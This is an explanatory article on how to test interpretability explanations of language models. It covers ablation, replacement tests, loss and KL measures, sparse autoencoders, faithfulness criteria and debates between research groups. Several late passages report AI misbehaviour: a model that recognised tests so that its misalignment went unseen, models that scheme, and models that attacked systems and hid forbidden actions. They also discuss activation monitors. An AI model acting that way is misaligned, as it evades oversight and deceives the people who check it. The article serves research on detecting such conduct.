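# How to tell whether a language model has been understood: measuring lost performance and explanation size

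## What it would mean to understand a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A chatbot produces its answers by repeating this step many times. Developers choose the training text and write the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules the finished network uses to predict text. An optimisation algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the network's predictions are good. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that studies a network's internal mechanisms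 and how they relate to its behaviour.

Researchers in that branch produce explanations, which are proposed accounts of how a model, or part of one, works. An explanation may consist of words, code, a diagram of connected parts or a mathematical argument. There is much less agreement on when an explanation is good enough to count as understanding. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have recently called for the field to make claims that are falsifiable and reproducible. An explanation of a language model is falsifiable only if somebody says in advance what result would show it to be wrong.

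### A program that could talk

Lucius Bushnaq, who was at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research when he co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), proposed his own standard in an online discussion. He wants to be able to sketch Python code that would talk, and to write it himself without using a numeric optimiser. He does not understand how GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, can talk at all, and he compares himself to a 17th-century scholar faced with a Toyota Corolla. The scholar has no idea how such a thing could move, and a basic account of the combustion engine would help him far more than a full blueprint of the car.

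Bushnaq used the comparison to criticize two habits in his field. One is hoping to make a model safe by describing every part of it and checking that each part looks harmless, an approach called enumerative safety. The other is talking about a basic trade-off between how complete and precise an explanation is and how long it is. He thinks both are premature, because someone who has never heard of combustion gains little from deciding how much detail to leave out of the blueprint.

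One commenter asked Bushnaq to put his wish in machine-learning terms by specifying how much loss of performance he would accept, over how wide a range of GPT-4's capabilities, and in how many lines of Python. The commenter doubted that anyone alive could write a comprehensible and reasonably short sketch of GPT-4 in a reasonable time, and asked whether Bushnaq would expect to manage it for a clever human's brain, which holds far less knowledge than GPT-4. Another participant thought this standard was too demanding, and read Bushnaq as wanting only readable code, in Python or any other sensible language, that could produce fairly coherent English.

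The two readings call for different tests. Code that speaks coherent English would show how talking is possible even if it resembled nothing inside GPT-4, whereas code that stands in for GPT-4 has to match that particular model. Some of the replies favoured the looser goal. One person would be content either to know the principles by which GPT-4 talks, without being able to build a talking machine from scratch, or to build one that spoke a toy language. Another thought it more promising to start from broad questions than from the model's parts, because starting from the parts might not yield an answer until researchers could explain arbitrary parts with high accuracy. If that is right, anyone who starts from the parts will find it hard to postpone precision, as Bushnaq would prefer to do.

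One participant questioned whether Bushnaq's sketch exists at all, replying that language models may have no key internal mechanisms and no short program that makes their workings plain. This participant guessed that something close to the sketch could exist but would explain disappointingly little, while something enormously complicated might exist that would be illuminating to anyone who could take it all in. Another suspected that every language model is a vast collection of rules of thumb, but made an exception for problems that really are simple, such as modular arithmetic, where training sometimes arrives at an elegant algorithm. Nobody in the discussion had evidence to settle the matter for a model the size of GPT-4. A researcher who worked on *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) also objected to the blueprint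 comparison itself, arguing that the thing to compress is the record of the model running on its data, not the list of its parts.

The most practical suggestion was to start with the small models that researchers trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Some of these models have only one or two layers and a few million parameters, yet they write recognisable English. A sceptic replied that simple rules plus many memorised word sequences could probably do as well, and wondered whether explaining such a model would reveal anything about GPT-4. After a morning with the models, the sceptic came round to the project. A one-layer model wrote about a girl called Chloe who goes out for a ride and is soon, without explanation, flying through the sky. A two-layer model wrote about a lazy bear who follows a bird to a mountain full of fruit, shares the fruit and goes home. The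 plot nearly holds together, although the bear ignores the bird's first request. Another participant, a parent, could imagine a small child telling the second story but not the first, and would have chosen a model with three or four layers to explain.

Reading a handful of stories is an appealing way to judge how well a model talks, but one of the participants who did this changed their mind within hours. The commenter's question about numbers was therefore fair. If a hand-written program had produced equally uneven stories, the participants would have had the same argument again, with no agreed way to settle it. Even the person who expected a converted TinyStories model to be tens or hundreds of megabytes of tangled code thought the result would be fascinating if it kept a significant fraction of the model's score. Checking that would require a way to score the model and a way to run the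 explanation so that it can be scored too.

### Inside the model

Language models process text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a common word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied extensively, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given some text, it outputs the probability that each token comes next, and these probabilities add up to one. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

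Nearly all current language models share a design known as the transformer. It turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the smallest version of GPT-2 each vector has 768 numbers and there are 12 layers. The vector at each position works as a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Every component takes the current total as its input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this to the vector $x$ at each position:

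$$x \leftarrow x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP}(x)$$

Only the attention step moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel, 12 per layer in the small GPT-2. For each token, a head computes how much weight to put on that token and on each earlier one, takes information from them in those proportions, and adds it to the total at that token's position. For example, a head might carry a character's name from the start of a story to the place where the name should appear again.

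The multilayer perceptron (MLP) handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a table of weights to get a longer list of numbers, moves the negative ones to zero or close to it, and multiplies by another table to return to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is the activation of one neuron. The small GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons in each layer and 36,864 in total. After the last layer, a final table of weights turns the total at each position into the probabilities for the next token.

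Each attention head and each MLP adds a vector to a sum, so an experimenter can test an explanation by removing one of those vectors, or replacing it with another, while the rest of the model still runs.

### Scoring the predictions

The usual score for a language model is its cross-entropy loss. The experimenter runs the model over real text, notes the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, takes the logarithms, averages them and flips the sign. For $N$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$:

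$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Suppose the text begins "The kettle" and continues "began to whistle", and the model gave "began" a probability of 1/4, "to" 1/2 and "whistle" 1/8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 1.386, 0.693 and 2.079, and the loss is their average, 1.386 nats per token. With logarithms to base 2, the three values are 2, 1 and 3, and the loss is 2 bits per token.

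Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats, here $e^{1.386} = 4$. On average, the model predicted these three tokens as well as if it had narrowed each choice to four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures. Neither reaches its minimum on ordinary text, because no reader can be certain what a writer will put next, so the difference between two losses on the same text is usually more informative than either loss alone. A rise of 0.1 nats in loss multiplies the perplexity by about 1.105, whatever the starting point.

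The loss is an average over tokens, so it can hide a large change in one ability. A model could become completely unable to do arithmetic and show almost no change in loss on a collection of novels. This is why the commenter asked about the range of capabilities as well as the amount of performance lost.

### Taking parts out and putting explanations in

Ablating part of a model means removing its contribution and measuring the effect. Zero ablation sets the contribution to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over some body of text. The choice can change the result. For example, a head might always add a number close to 5 to some entry in the total, sometimes 4.8 and sometimes 5.2. Later layers will have adjusted to the constant 5 during training, so zero ablation may reduce performance a lot for reasons unrelated to the information the head carries. Mean ablation keeps the 5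 and removes only the variation.

Ablation shows that a part of the model matters for a given text, but not what the part does. To test an explanation of what it does, researchers can run a replacement test, in which they substitute the explanation's output for the part's own, run the rest of the model as before, and measure what changes.

According to Barez and colleagues, researchers who inspected recurrent networks by hand before the transformer found single neurons that tracked quotes, brackets and line length. An explanation of a neuron that seems to track quotation marks might read "active inside quotation marks, inactive outside them". To test it, the experimenter turns it into a rule that gives a number for every token, say 2.0 inside quotation marks and 0 elsewhere. The experimenter then runs the model on fresh text, replacing the neuron's activation at each token with the rule's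 number before the later layers run. If the loss is 3.00 nats with the real neuron and 3.02 with the rule, the replacement has increased the loss by 0.02 nats, which raises the perplexity from about 20.1 to about 20.5.

Whether a 0.02-nat increase in loss is small depends on how much the loss rises when the neuron is ablated by fixing it at its average. If ablation also gives a loss of 3.02, the rule about quotation marks has done no better than a constant, and the increase is small only because the neuron matters little to this text. If ablation instead gives 3.40, the rule has preserved most of what the neuron does. The test also needs a specific number, here 2.0, which the description "active inside quotation marks" doesn't give, and a sound idea can fail the test if that number is chosen poorly.

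Single neurons are often awkward things to explain, because many of them seem to respond to several unrelated kinds of text. The sparse autoencoder is one response to this. It is an extra network, which researchers train on the activations of a model they have already finished training, and it re-expresses each activation vector $x$ through a much larger set of units $f$, few of which are active at once:

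$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. In the standard version, training minimises the sum $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of the original vector, the second penalises activity in the units, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Where this works, each unit responds to one recognisable thing and a person can label it. A transcoder has the same structure, but it takes the input of an MLP and tries to reproduce that MLP's output, so it stands in for a step of computation and not just for a set of activations. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders to decades of work on sparse coding, and date their use on models with billions of parameters to around mid-2024. One participant in the TinyStories discussion proposed starting by training sparse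 autoencoders on every layer, with transcoders for the MLPs.

Both kinds of network allow a replacement test, because $\hat{x}$ can go into the model in place of $x$, but neither is small. An autoencoder with 16,384 units for the 768-number vectors of the small GPT-2 has about 25 million weights and covers only one position in the stack, while the whole model has about 124 million weights. An explanation that uses the autoencoder also has to describe its units.

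### Two explanations that nobody would accept

The one-layer TinyStories model that wrote about Chloe has about 21 million parameters. Someone could claim to have explained it completely by handing over a file of all 21 million numbers, with a page or two of Python to multiply them in the right order. This explanation would pass every replacement test, because it replaces the model with itself and so leaves the loss unchanged on any text. It would also meet the plainest part of Bushnaq's request, since it is Python code that talks. It would fail only his condition that no numeric optimiser should come between the programmer and the program, which makes that condition the most important part of the request. At 16 bits per number, the file would take up 42 megabytes, and a person who read all of it would know no more than before about how the model keeps track of Chloe's name.

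The slide presentation *guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability* makes the same criticism of an explanation similar to this file, "I ran the model", which traces the computation on every relevant input. The slides describe it as fully faithful but useless for many applications because it is so long. They also warn that if researchers automate the search for explanations and reward only faithfulness, this trace gets the highest possible score, so finding a better explanation cannot increase the reward.

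The explanation "it predicts likely words" is at the other end. It is true, four words long, and easy to follow. But a replacement test requires probabilities, and the explanation doesn't specify which words are likely. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the only fair reading is to give each token the same probability, which would generate random tokens. The loss is then $\ln 50{,}000$, or about 10.8 nats, and the perplexity is 50,000.

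A defender could improve the explanation by adding a table of how common each token is. The loss would fall a long way, but the explanation would now include 50,000 numbers, and it would still make the same prediction after "Once upon a" as after "The kettle began to". A table of how often each token follows another would reduce the loss further, but it would have room for 2.5 billion entries, most of them empty, while the model itself has 21 million numbers.

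## Deciding what the explanation is for and what it must cover

Everyone would reject the file of weights and the four-word explanation. Most explanations fall between these two, and whether one is good enough depends on what it will be used for. Someone curious about how GPT-2 continues a repeated phrase can ignore nearly everything else in the model, but a company that needs to know whether its model would ever help someone build a weapon can't. So before picking a threshold for lost performance, the person setting the test has to decide what the explanation is for, how much of the model it covers, which inputs it must hold for, and whether it must match the model's internal steps or only its outputs.

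### What different purposes demand

An explanation meant for scientific insight has the lowest standard to meet. Induction heads, for example, are attention heads that look for an earlier appearance of the current token and predict whatever followed it. If a story has mentioned "Chloe Baker" and the latest word is "Chloe", an induction head makes "Baker" more likely. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online dialogue between researchers from the time of GPT-4, participants estimated that code doing exactly this would close only 10 to 20% of the performance gap between mean-ablated heads and real ones. One of them still valued the discovery because it ruled out the possibility that language models are incomprehensible inside. For this purpose, an explanation can lose a lot of performance and leave rare inputs for later, as long as nobody claims that induction is all these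 heads do.

Someone who wants to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs needs an explanation that covers any rare inputs that matter, and can tolerate errors only where they do little harm. A good average score is weak evidence that an explanation does this, because much of a model's score comes from easy things such as basic syntax. One participant in the dialogue made a rough estimate for GPT-4, using a baseline that predicts text only from the frequencies of tokens and token pairs. By this estimate, an explanation that closed less than 98% of the gap between the baseline and GPT-4 would predict text no better than GPT-3.5, so it might explain none of the abilities GPT-4 gained over GPT-3.5. Another participant doubted that anyone needs 99%, arguing that GPT-4's advantage lies in a few crucial places where GPT-3.5 goes wrong, not in being 1% better everywhere. If that is right, it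 makes sense to test the explanation on those cases separately, since even an average of 99% could leave them out.

To edit a model, a developer has to know which parts produce the unwanted behaviour and what else those parts do. The explanation can ignore most of the network, so it doesn't need to work as a replacement for the whole model. But it does need to cover rare inputs that involve the edited parts, because side effects will turn up there.

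Ruling out rare dangerous behaviour is the hardest purpose for an explanation to serve, and average loss is almost useless for it. Suppose a model produces harmful text after an unusual trigger, and an explanation leaves the trigger out. If the omission raises the loss by 10 nats on one token in a million, the average loss rises by only 0.00001 nats. Random testing is not much better. To be 95% confident that something happens less than once in a million inputs, a tester must find no instances in about three million random inputs, and an attacker does not choose inputs at random. One participant in the dialogue guessed that enumerative safety would need something like 99.9% of performance explained, and was pessimistic about getting there. Someone would still have to show that the remaining 0.1% did not contain the dangerous behaviour.

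### How much of the model, and on which inputs

An explanation of one component has to account for everything that component does. An explanation of one behaviour has to account for every component involved, but only on text where the behaviour occurs. An explanation of the whole model has to account for everything that every component does.

Head 7 in layer 10 of the small GPT-2 is a good example of a single component. Researchers concluded that it performs copy suppression, which means it lowers the probability of a word that has already appeared when earlier layers predict it again. They tested this on the full range of text, and according to the dialogue, they could explain 77% of the head's effect on loss by restricting it to copy suppression. The figure fell to between 30 and 40% when they used a more specific account of how the head does this, and another participant in the dialogue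 would not call that a complete explanation.

The small GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The best-known explanation of a single behaviour is the circuit that researchers found for this in 2022. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, points out in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the circuit contains more than two dozen attention heads and does not cover the MLPs. The circuit is large for such a simple behaviour, and it explains little of what the same heads do on other text.

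A claim can be true on one set of inputs and false on a wider one. Take again the neuron that seems to track quotation marks, where replacing it with a rule cost 0.02 nats. Suppose the test text was all novels, and that in computer code the same neuron tracks unclosed brackets, so that the rule costs 0.5 nats there. On a mixture of 95% novels and 5% code, the average cost is

$$0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.044 \text{ nats.}$$

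The explanation is good for novels and wrong for code, but this looks like only a slight loss of accuracy. A developer who switched the neuron off to change how the model writes dialogue would also damage the code it writes.

Something similar has happened with real neurons. One participant in the dialogue helped report a neuron for French text, and acknowledged that the group had studied it only on EuroParl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, and not on the far more varied Pile. The model turned out to have several French neurons, some much more important than others, so "detects French" probably leaves out what each of them is for. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes a worse case. In 2021, researchers found a compelling pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early Google language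 model. On a different dataset, the neuron responded most strongly to entirely different kinds of sentences. The article also describes a months-long DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which the components identified for one task performed less well after the task's format changed slightly.

The widest set of inputs includes internal states that ordinary text would never produce, such as those created by ablating part of the network. To show that a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, the experimenter ablates everything outside it, replacing each part's activity with an average, and checks that the behaviour survives. The result depends on which text the averages are taken over. Every prompt in the Mary and John task should be completed with a name, so a head's average over those prompts can still contain the information that a name comes next, and the circuit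 doesn't have to supply it. Gao and colleagues average over all the pretraining text instead, which removes that information and makes the test harder to pass.

Failing such a test is harder to interpret than passing it. In the dialogue, one participant thought some of the lost performance might come from clumsy ablations, which can disturb the scale of the activations or break up pairs of heads that partly cancel each other out. Another saw no reason to rule out an important error in the explanation itself.

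Explanations of narrow tasks also may not add up to an explanation of the whole model. A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay asked whether researchers could cover all the relevant data with small regions, each with its own valid explanation, and still have no explanation that holds globally. Anyone who hopes to explain the whole model by explaining many narrow tasks is assuming that this won't happen.

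### Matching the outputs and matching the steps

Two programs can produce the same outputs by different methods. To sum the whole numbers from 1 to $n$, one program might add them one at a time, while another multiplies $n$ by $n+1$ and halves the result. Comparing their outputs will never reveal which method a program uses. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw a similar distinction for explanations of neural networks. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's. This means that, over a stated distribution of data, the activations $s_i$ that the explanation gives for each layer $i$ must closely match the model's own activations $x_i$. The definition doesn't specify how close the match must be.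 It also assumes that there is something definite to match, an ideal account of the model's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the "ur-explanation".

Tey and Jiang, in *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, aimed only for behavioural faithfulness. They trained a small code-writing model to produce Python programs that reproduce a set of inputs and outputs, and rewarded it for the fraction of cases the programs got right. They applied the method to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they asked whether to buy various houses, given the cost, floor area and distance from a school. The resulting program returns yes if the house costs less than 150,000, has more than 1,000 square feet and is more than 0.2 units from the school. It matched Gemini's answer on 87% of held-out cases. When Gemini was asked to pick its favourite of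 two numbers, a program that always returns the second one matched its choice 72% of the time.

The house program is short, readable and often right, although 87% would be less impressive if Gemini turned down most of the houses, because a program that always output "no" would then score well too. Tey and Jiang go further and write that "the model applies a conjunctive rule with specific thresholds". Agreement on outputs cannot show this, because Gemini might weigh the three numbers smoothly against one another and still give the same answer as the rule for most houses. Elsewhere they are more careful, saying that such a program describes what a model does and that mechanistic analysis can explain how. The program might be enough to predict Gemini's advice on similar houses, but it doesn't help anyone find and change the part of Gemini that produces the advice.

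An explanation can also have roughly the right structure but the wrong outputs. Tey and Jiang tested their method on programs they already knew, including a grade calculator. The method tended to recover the calculator's nested conditions but misplace the thresholds, for example putting the boundary between A and B at 90 instead of 93. The best program it found for the grade calculator passed only 52% of the test cases.

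### Simple, fruitful and hard to vary

Several explanations of the same model may all look valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and reached contradictory explanations of the same model. To choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi use properties that philosophers of science have treated as signs that a theory is true. They list more than a dozen, but consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important for this choice.

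Simplicity might mean that an explanation refers to few things, that its description is short, or that a short program could generate it, and these measures can rank the same explanations differently. Fruitfulness is the probability $P(x_I \mid E)$ that the explanation $E$ gives to data $x_I$ that nobody had when they devised it, including data from outside the original problem. The idea of being hard to vary comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who objects to theories that their defenders can adjust to fit whatever happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's version is that an explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

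$$hv(E) = \log P(x_T \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $x_T$ is the data used to find the explanation and $k(E)$ is its complexity. Suppose someone adds an exception for italics to the explanation about quotation marks. If writing the exception down takes 30 bits and it improves the log probability of the data by 12 bits, the score falls by 18 bits and the exception isn't worth having. If it improves the log probability by 50 bits, the score rises by 20, so the original explanation wasn't hard to vary.

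Sparse autoencoders are weak by this standard because some of their units help to reconstruct the activations but have little effect on what the model does next, so a researcher could change the account of those units almost freely. Simplicity is a less reliable guide, because it favours true explanations only if the model's own mechanism is fairly simple. If the mechanism consists of many special cases, a faithful explanation must include them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they rely on this assumption. Their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it.

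### Four conditions for a valid interpretation

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) give conditions that researchers can check to tell whether an interpretation's steps match the model's. They divide the model $t$ into a sequence of steps and require the interpretation to be a program with the same number of steps. The program works with human-readable symbols, so a function $\alpha_i$ translates the model's activations after step $i$ into symbols, and $\gamma_i$ translates symbols back.

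Write $T_i$ for the model's first $i$ steps, $R_i$ for its remaining steps, $h_i$ for step $i$ of the interpretation and $H_i$ for the interpretation's first $i$ steps. For an input $x$ drawn from the chosen distribution, each of these equations must hold with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, at every step $i$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Prefix equivalence:}\quad & \alpha_i(T_i(x)) = H_i(\alpha_0(x)) \\
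\text{Component equivalence:}\quad & \alpha_i(T_i(x)) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{i-1}(x))) \\
\text{Prefix replaceability:}\quad & t(x) = R_i(\gamma_i(H_i(\alpha_0(x)))) \\
\text{Component replaceability:}\quad & t(x) = R_i(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(T_{i-1}(x)))))
\end{aligned}
$$

The component conditions test one step at a time, giving each step of the interpretation a correct starting point from the real model. The prefix conditions run the interpretation from the beginning, so errors in earlier steps carry into later ones. The equivalence conditions compare internal states, while the replaceability conditions compare final outputs. Component replaceability is therefore a replacement test on a single step.

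An explanation can pass the component conditions and still fail the prefix conditions, because errors can accumulate. If each of 12 steps is wrong on 2% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on up to 24%. With 50 such steps, it could be wrong on every input. Palumbo and colleagues note that a well-known 2023 study of a small model trained on modular addition offered evidence similar to what the component conditions require, but none for the prefix conditions.

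They applied all four conditions to that model and to a small transformer of their own, which predicts whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. On their interpretation, this transformer first parses the formula into clauses and then tries different combinations of true and false values for the variables. There are at most 32 such combinations. To estimate $\epsilon$, they count violations on test inputs and calculate a confidence interval. If 1,000 random inputs produce no violations, a tester can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below about 0.3%. That bound would be excellent for most scientific purposes, but it is far too loose to rule out a one-in-a-million danger.

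The conditions need some adapting for language models. They require outputs to be exactly equal, so the tester first reduces the model's probabilities to its top choice or choices. An interpretation could then pick the same top token as the model every time and still have a much higher cross-entropy loss. The conditions also set no limit on the program's length, and Palumbo and colleagues leave it to people in each field to judge whether a person can read it.

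### Should anyone aim for complete understanding?

Leading interpretability researchers disagree about which of these purposes should come first, and so about how strict the tests should be. Gao wants to understand networks fully, through circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour they explain, for two reasons. First, a model's behaviour may not reveal whether it is scheming. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, when a debugger would quickly show how many of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. Second, future AI will probably look very different from today's, and people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

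Bushnaq thought it premature to worry about precision, but Gao wants more rigour now. Gao doesn't think the field first needs a watertight definition of full understanding, although the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, has proposed one. Gao says the strongest metrics anyone can devise give every existing technique a score of exactly zero, so researchers have to start with weaker metrics and tighten them as their techniques improve. Gao also sees an incentive problem, because few people want to write a paper whose results on a harder test look no more impressive than older results on an easier one. Gao's group has found much smaller circuits than the one for Mary and John, though in models it trained to be sparse.

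One commenter replied that full human understanding is unattainable because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person could keep in mind. The commenter suggested that Gao might settle for a person who can answer any particular question given enough time. But to be certain of an answer, that person would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it. The commenter thought strong but imperfect arguments were a more realistic goal, but had become less hopeful about those too, partly because networks can compensate when an experimenter removes a part. At that point, the commenter no longer saw why the project would be called ambitious. Gao concedes in the essay that full understanding may be impossible, but defends pursuing it as a bet that would be unusually valuable if it succeeded.

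Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a real safety goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain that they spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and learned little from better scores for approximation error. They could not say how low the error had to be, or what a lower but still non-zero error would allow anyone to do. They learned more from trying to use the autoencoders. For example, they had expected classifiers built on them to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false.

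Their leading example comes from Anthropic, whose tests had found no misaligned behaviour in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They didn't need to explain the rest of the model. If usefulness is the standard, the acceptable error depends on the task, and a general threshold isn't worth arguing over. A proxy task can still test understanding, as when one group of researchers trains a hidden goal into a model and another group tries to discover it.

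Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that only detects explicit admissions would do well on a poor benchmark and miss strategic deception. One critic argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for, and that demanding a practical story steers people away from important science. Nanda's team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to pursue it, but believes that researchers' tastes already draw too many people to it. A supporter of Gao worried that developers who select models using a practical warning signal encourage models whose problems don't trigger the signal, whereas deeper understanding would help developers correct the cause. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reported that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably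 dead". In their essay, Nanda's team write more mildly that ambitious goals might still work with more time and investment.

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a complete explanation of a model could be small enough for a person to understand. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could distil its behaviour into less than a kilobyte, which is about a paragraph. If someone could, the model could probably be far smaller. They also argue that compression loses the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where danger often arises. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study the weather without tracking molecules, and judging success by whether researchers can control the model's behaviour.

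A kilobyte is a very tight limit, though. People learn textbooks and large software projects, which are thousands of times longer, a piece at a time. So the argument, while strong against a one-paragraph explanation, is much weaker against one the length of a textbook. The point about edge cases applies to any explanation that leaves something out, and it matters most to anyone trying to rule out rare behaviour. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, no explanation of a large model will pass a test that requires it to be both short and close to the model's full performance.

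They also say that interpretability has had almost no practical benefit. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts gives two counterexamples. In 2013 an early method for interpreting image classifiers led to a state-of-the-art classifier, and the discovery of induction heads later contributed to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers. These examples show that interpretability has been useful, but they came from partial explanations and don't show that complete ones are possible.

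In 2025, Gao listed the circuit tracing done by Anthropic's interpretability team among the ambitious approaches, but the team has since moved towards Nanda's position. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, but had shifted over the past year towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why.

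Someone investigating one such incident needs to find its cause, and can leave most of the model unexplained. A monitor that inspects activations needs to catch the targeted misbehaviour without too many false alarms, and its designers can measure how well it does this without asking how well an explanation predicts ordinary text. But to claim that the monitor never misses anything, they would have to account for the rare inputs too.

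## Measuring how much performance the explanation loses

A replacement test produces two sets of predictions on the same text, one from the original model and one from the "explained model", which is the same network with the explanation replacing the part it explains. Every measure of lost performance compares these two sets, and some also use a third set from a baseline. The measures can give very different results for the same explanation, so a researcher who chooses among them after seeing the results can make a poor explanation look good.

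### Rises in loss and perplexity

The simplest measure is the difference between the two cross-entropy losses. If the original model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at position $i$, and the explained model gives it $q_i$, the rise in loss over $N$ tokens is

$$\Delta L = L_{\text{expl}} - L_{\text{orig}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Many papers report the percentage rise in perplexity instead, which carries the same information:

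$$\Delta \text{PPL} = 100\left(\frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{expl}}}{\text{PPL}_{\text{orig}}} - 1\right) = 100\left(e^{\Delta L} - 1\right).$$

Taking the logarithm of the perplexity ratio converts it back to a rise in loss. A 16% rise in perplexity is $\ln 1.16$, or about 0.148 nats per token, which is 0.214 bits. A rise of 0.01 nats in loss raises perplexity by almost exactly 1%. The loss rises by a different percentage than the perplexity. If the original loss is 3.19 nats, a rise of 0.148 nats is 4.6% of it, so "loss rose by 4.6%" and "perplexity rose by 16%" can describe the same result.

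Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, used this perplexity formula in work on making training more efficient. Halfway through training a model with 124 million parameters, they fixed how much weight a quarter of its attention heads put on each position, regardless of the text. The model's final perplexity was 0.77% higher than that of a model with ordinary heads. For a model with a billion parameters, the increase was 0.51%. These losses are tiny, under 0.008 nats, but the rest of the network had half of its training left to adjust to the fixed heads. Someone testing an explanation of a finished model wants to know the performance loss before any adjustment. Which heads look replaceable can also depend on whether training continues, since the score that best predicted the immediate loss from replacing a single head was not the best guide for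 choosing heads when it did.

Both formulas use only the probability of the token that came next, and both let better predictions on some tokens cancel worse predictions on others. If the explained model doubles the probability of half the tokens and halves the probability of the other half, $\Delta L$ is zero, although the two models disagree at every position. $\Delta L$ can also be negative, which means the explained model predicts the text better than the original model does. In that case, the explanation has left out some of the original model's mistakes.

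Hand-written explanations can also assign zero probability to words that occur. If a program allows only three possible words after "The kettle began to", one other word in a million makes its average loss infinite. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model could likewise be extremely capable but have infinite perplexity because it never uses the letter "Z". The usual remedy is to mix in a small share of uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a share of 1%, the loss on any token is at most about 15.4 nats, and the mixing adds at most about 0.01 nats to the loss on any token. The tester should state the share, since it determines the loss on tokens to which the explanation gave zero probability.

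### Distance from the original model

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the whole list of next-token probabilities. If the original model's distribution at some position is $P$ and the explained model's is $Q$, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P(k) \ln\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)},$$

where the sum runs over every token $k$ in the vocabulary. The tester averages this over positions. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical and never negative, so a good match in one place cannot cancel a bad match in another.

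Suppose that after "The kettle began to" the original model gives "whistle" a probability of 0.5, "boil" 0.4 and "sing" 0.1, while the explained model gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the text continues with "whistle", the loss does not change at all. The KL divergence is

$$0.5\ln 1 + 0.4\ln 4 + 0.1\ln\tfrac{1}{4} \approx 0.416 \text{ nats},$$

because the explanation has "boil" and "sing" the wrong way round. The two measures are closely related. If the test text came from the original model itself, the expected rise in loss would equal the KL divergence. On text written by people they come apart, and KL divergence is the better measure of whether the explanation is about this particular model, since it asks for the model's errors as well as its successes.

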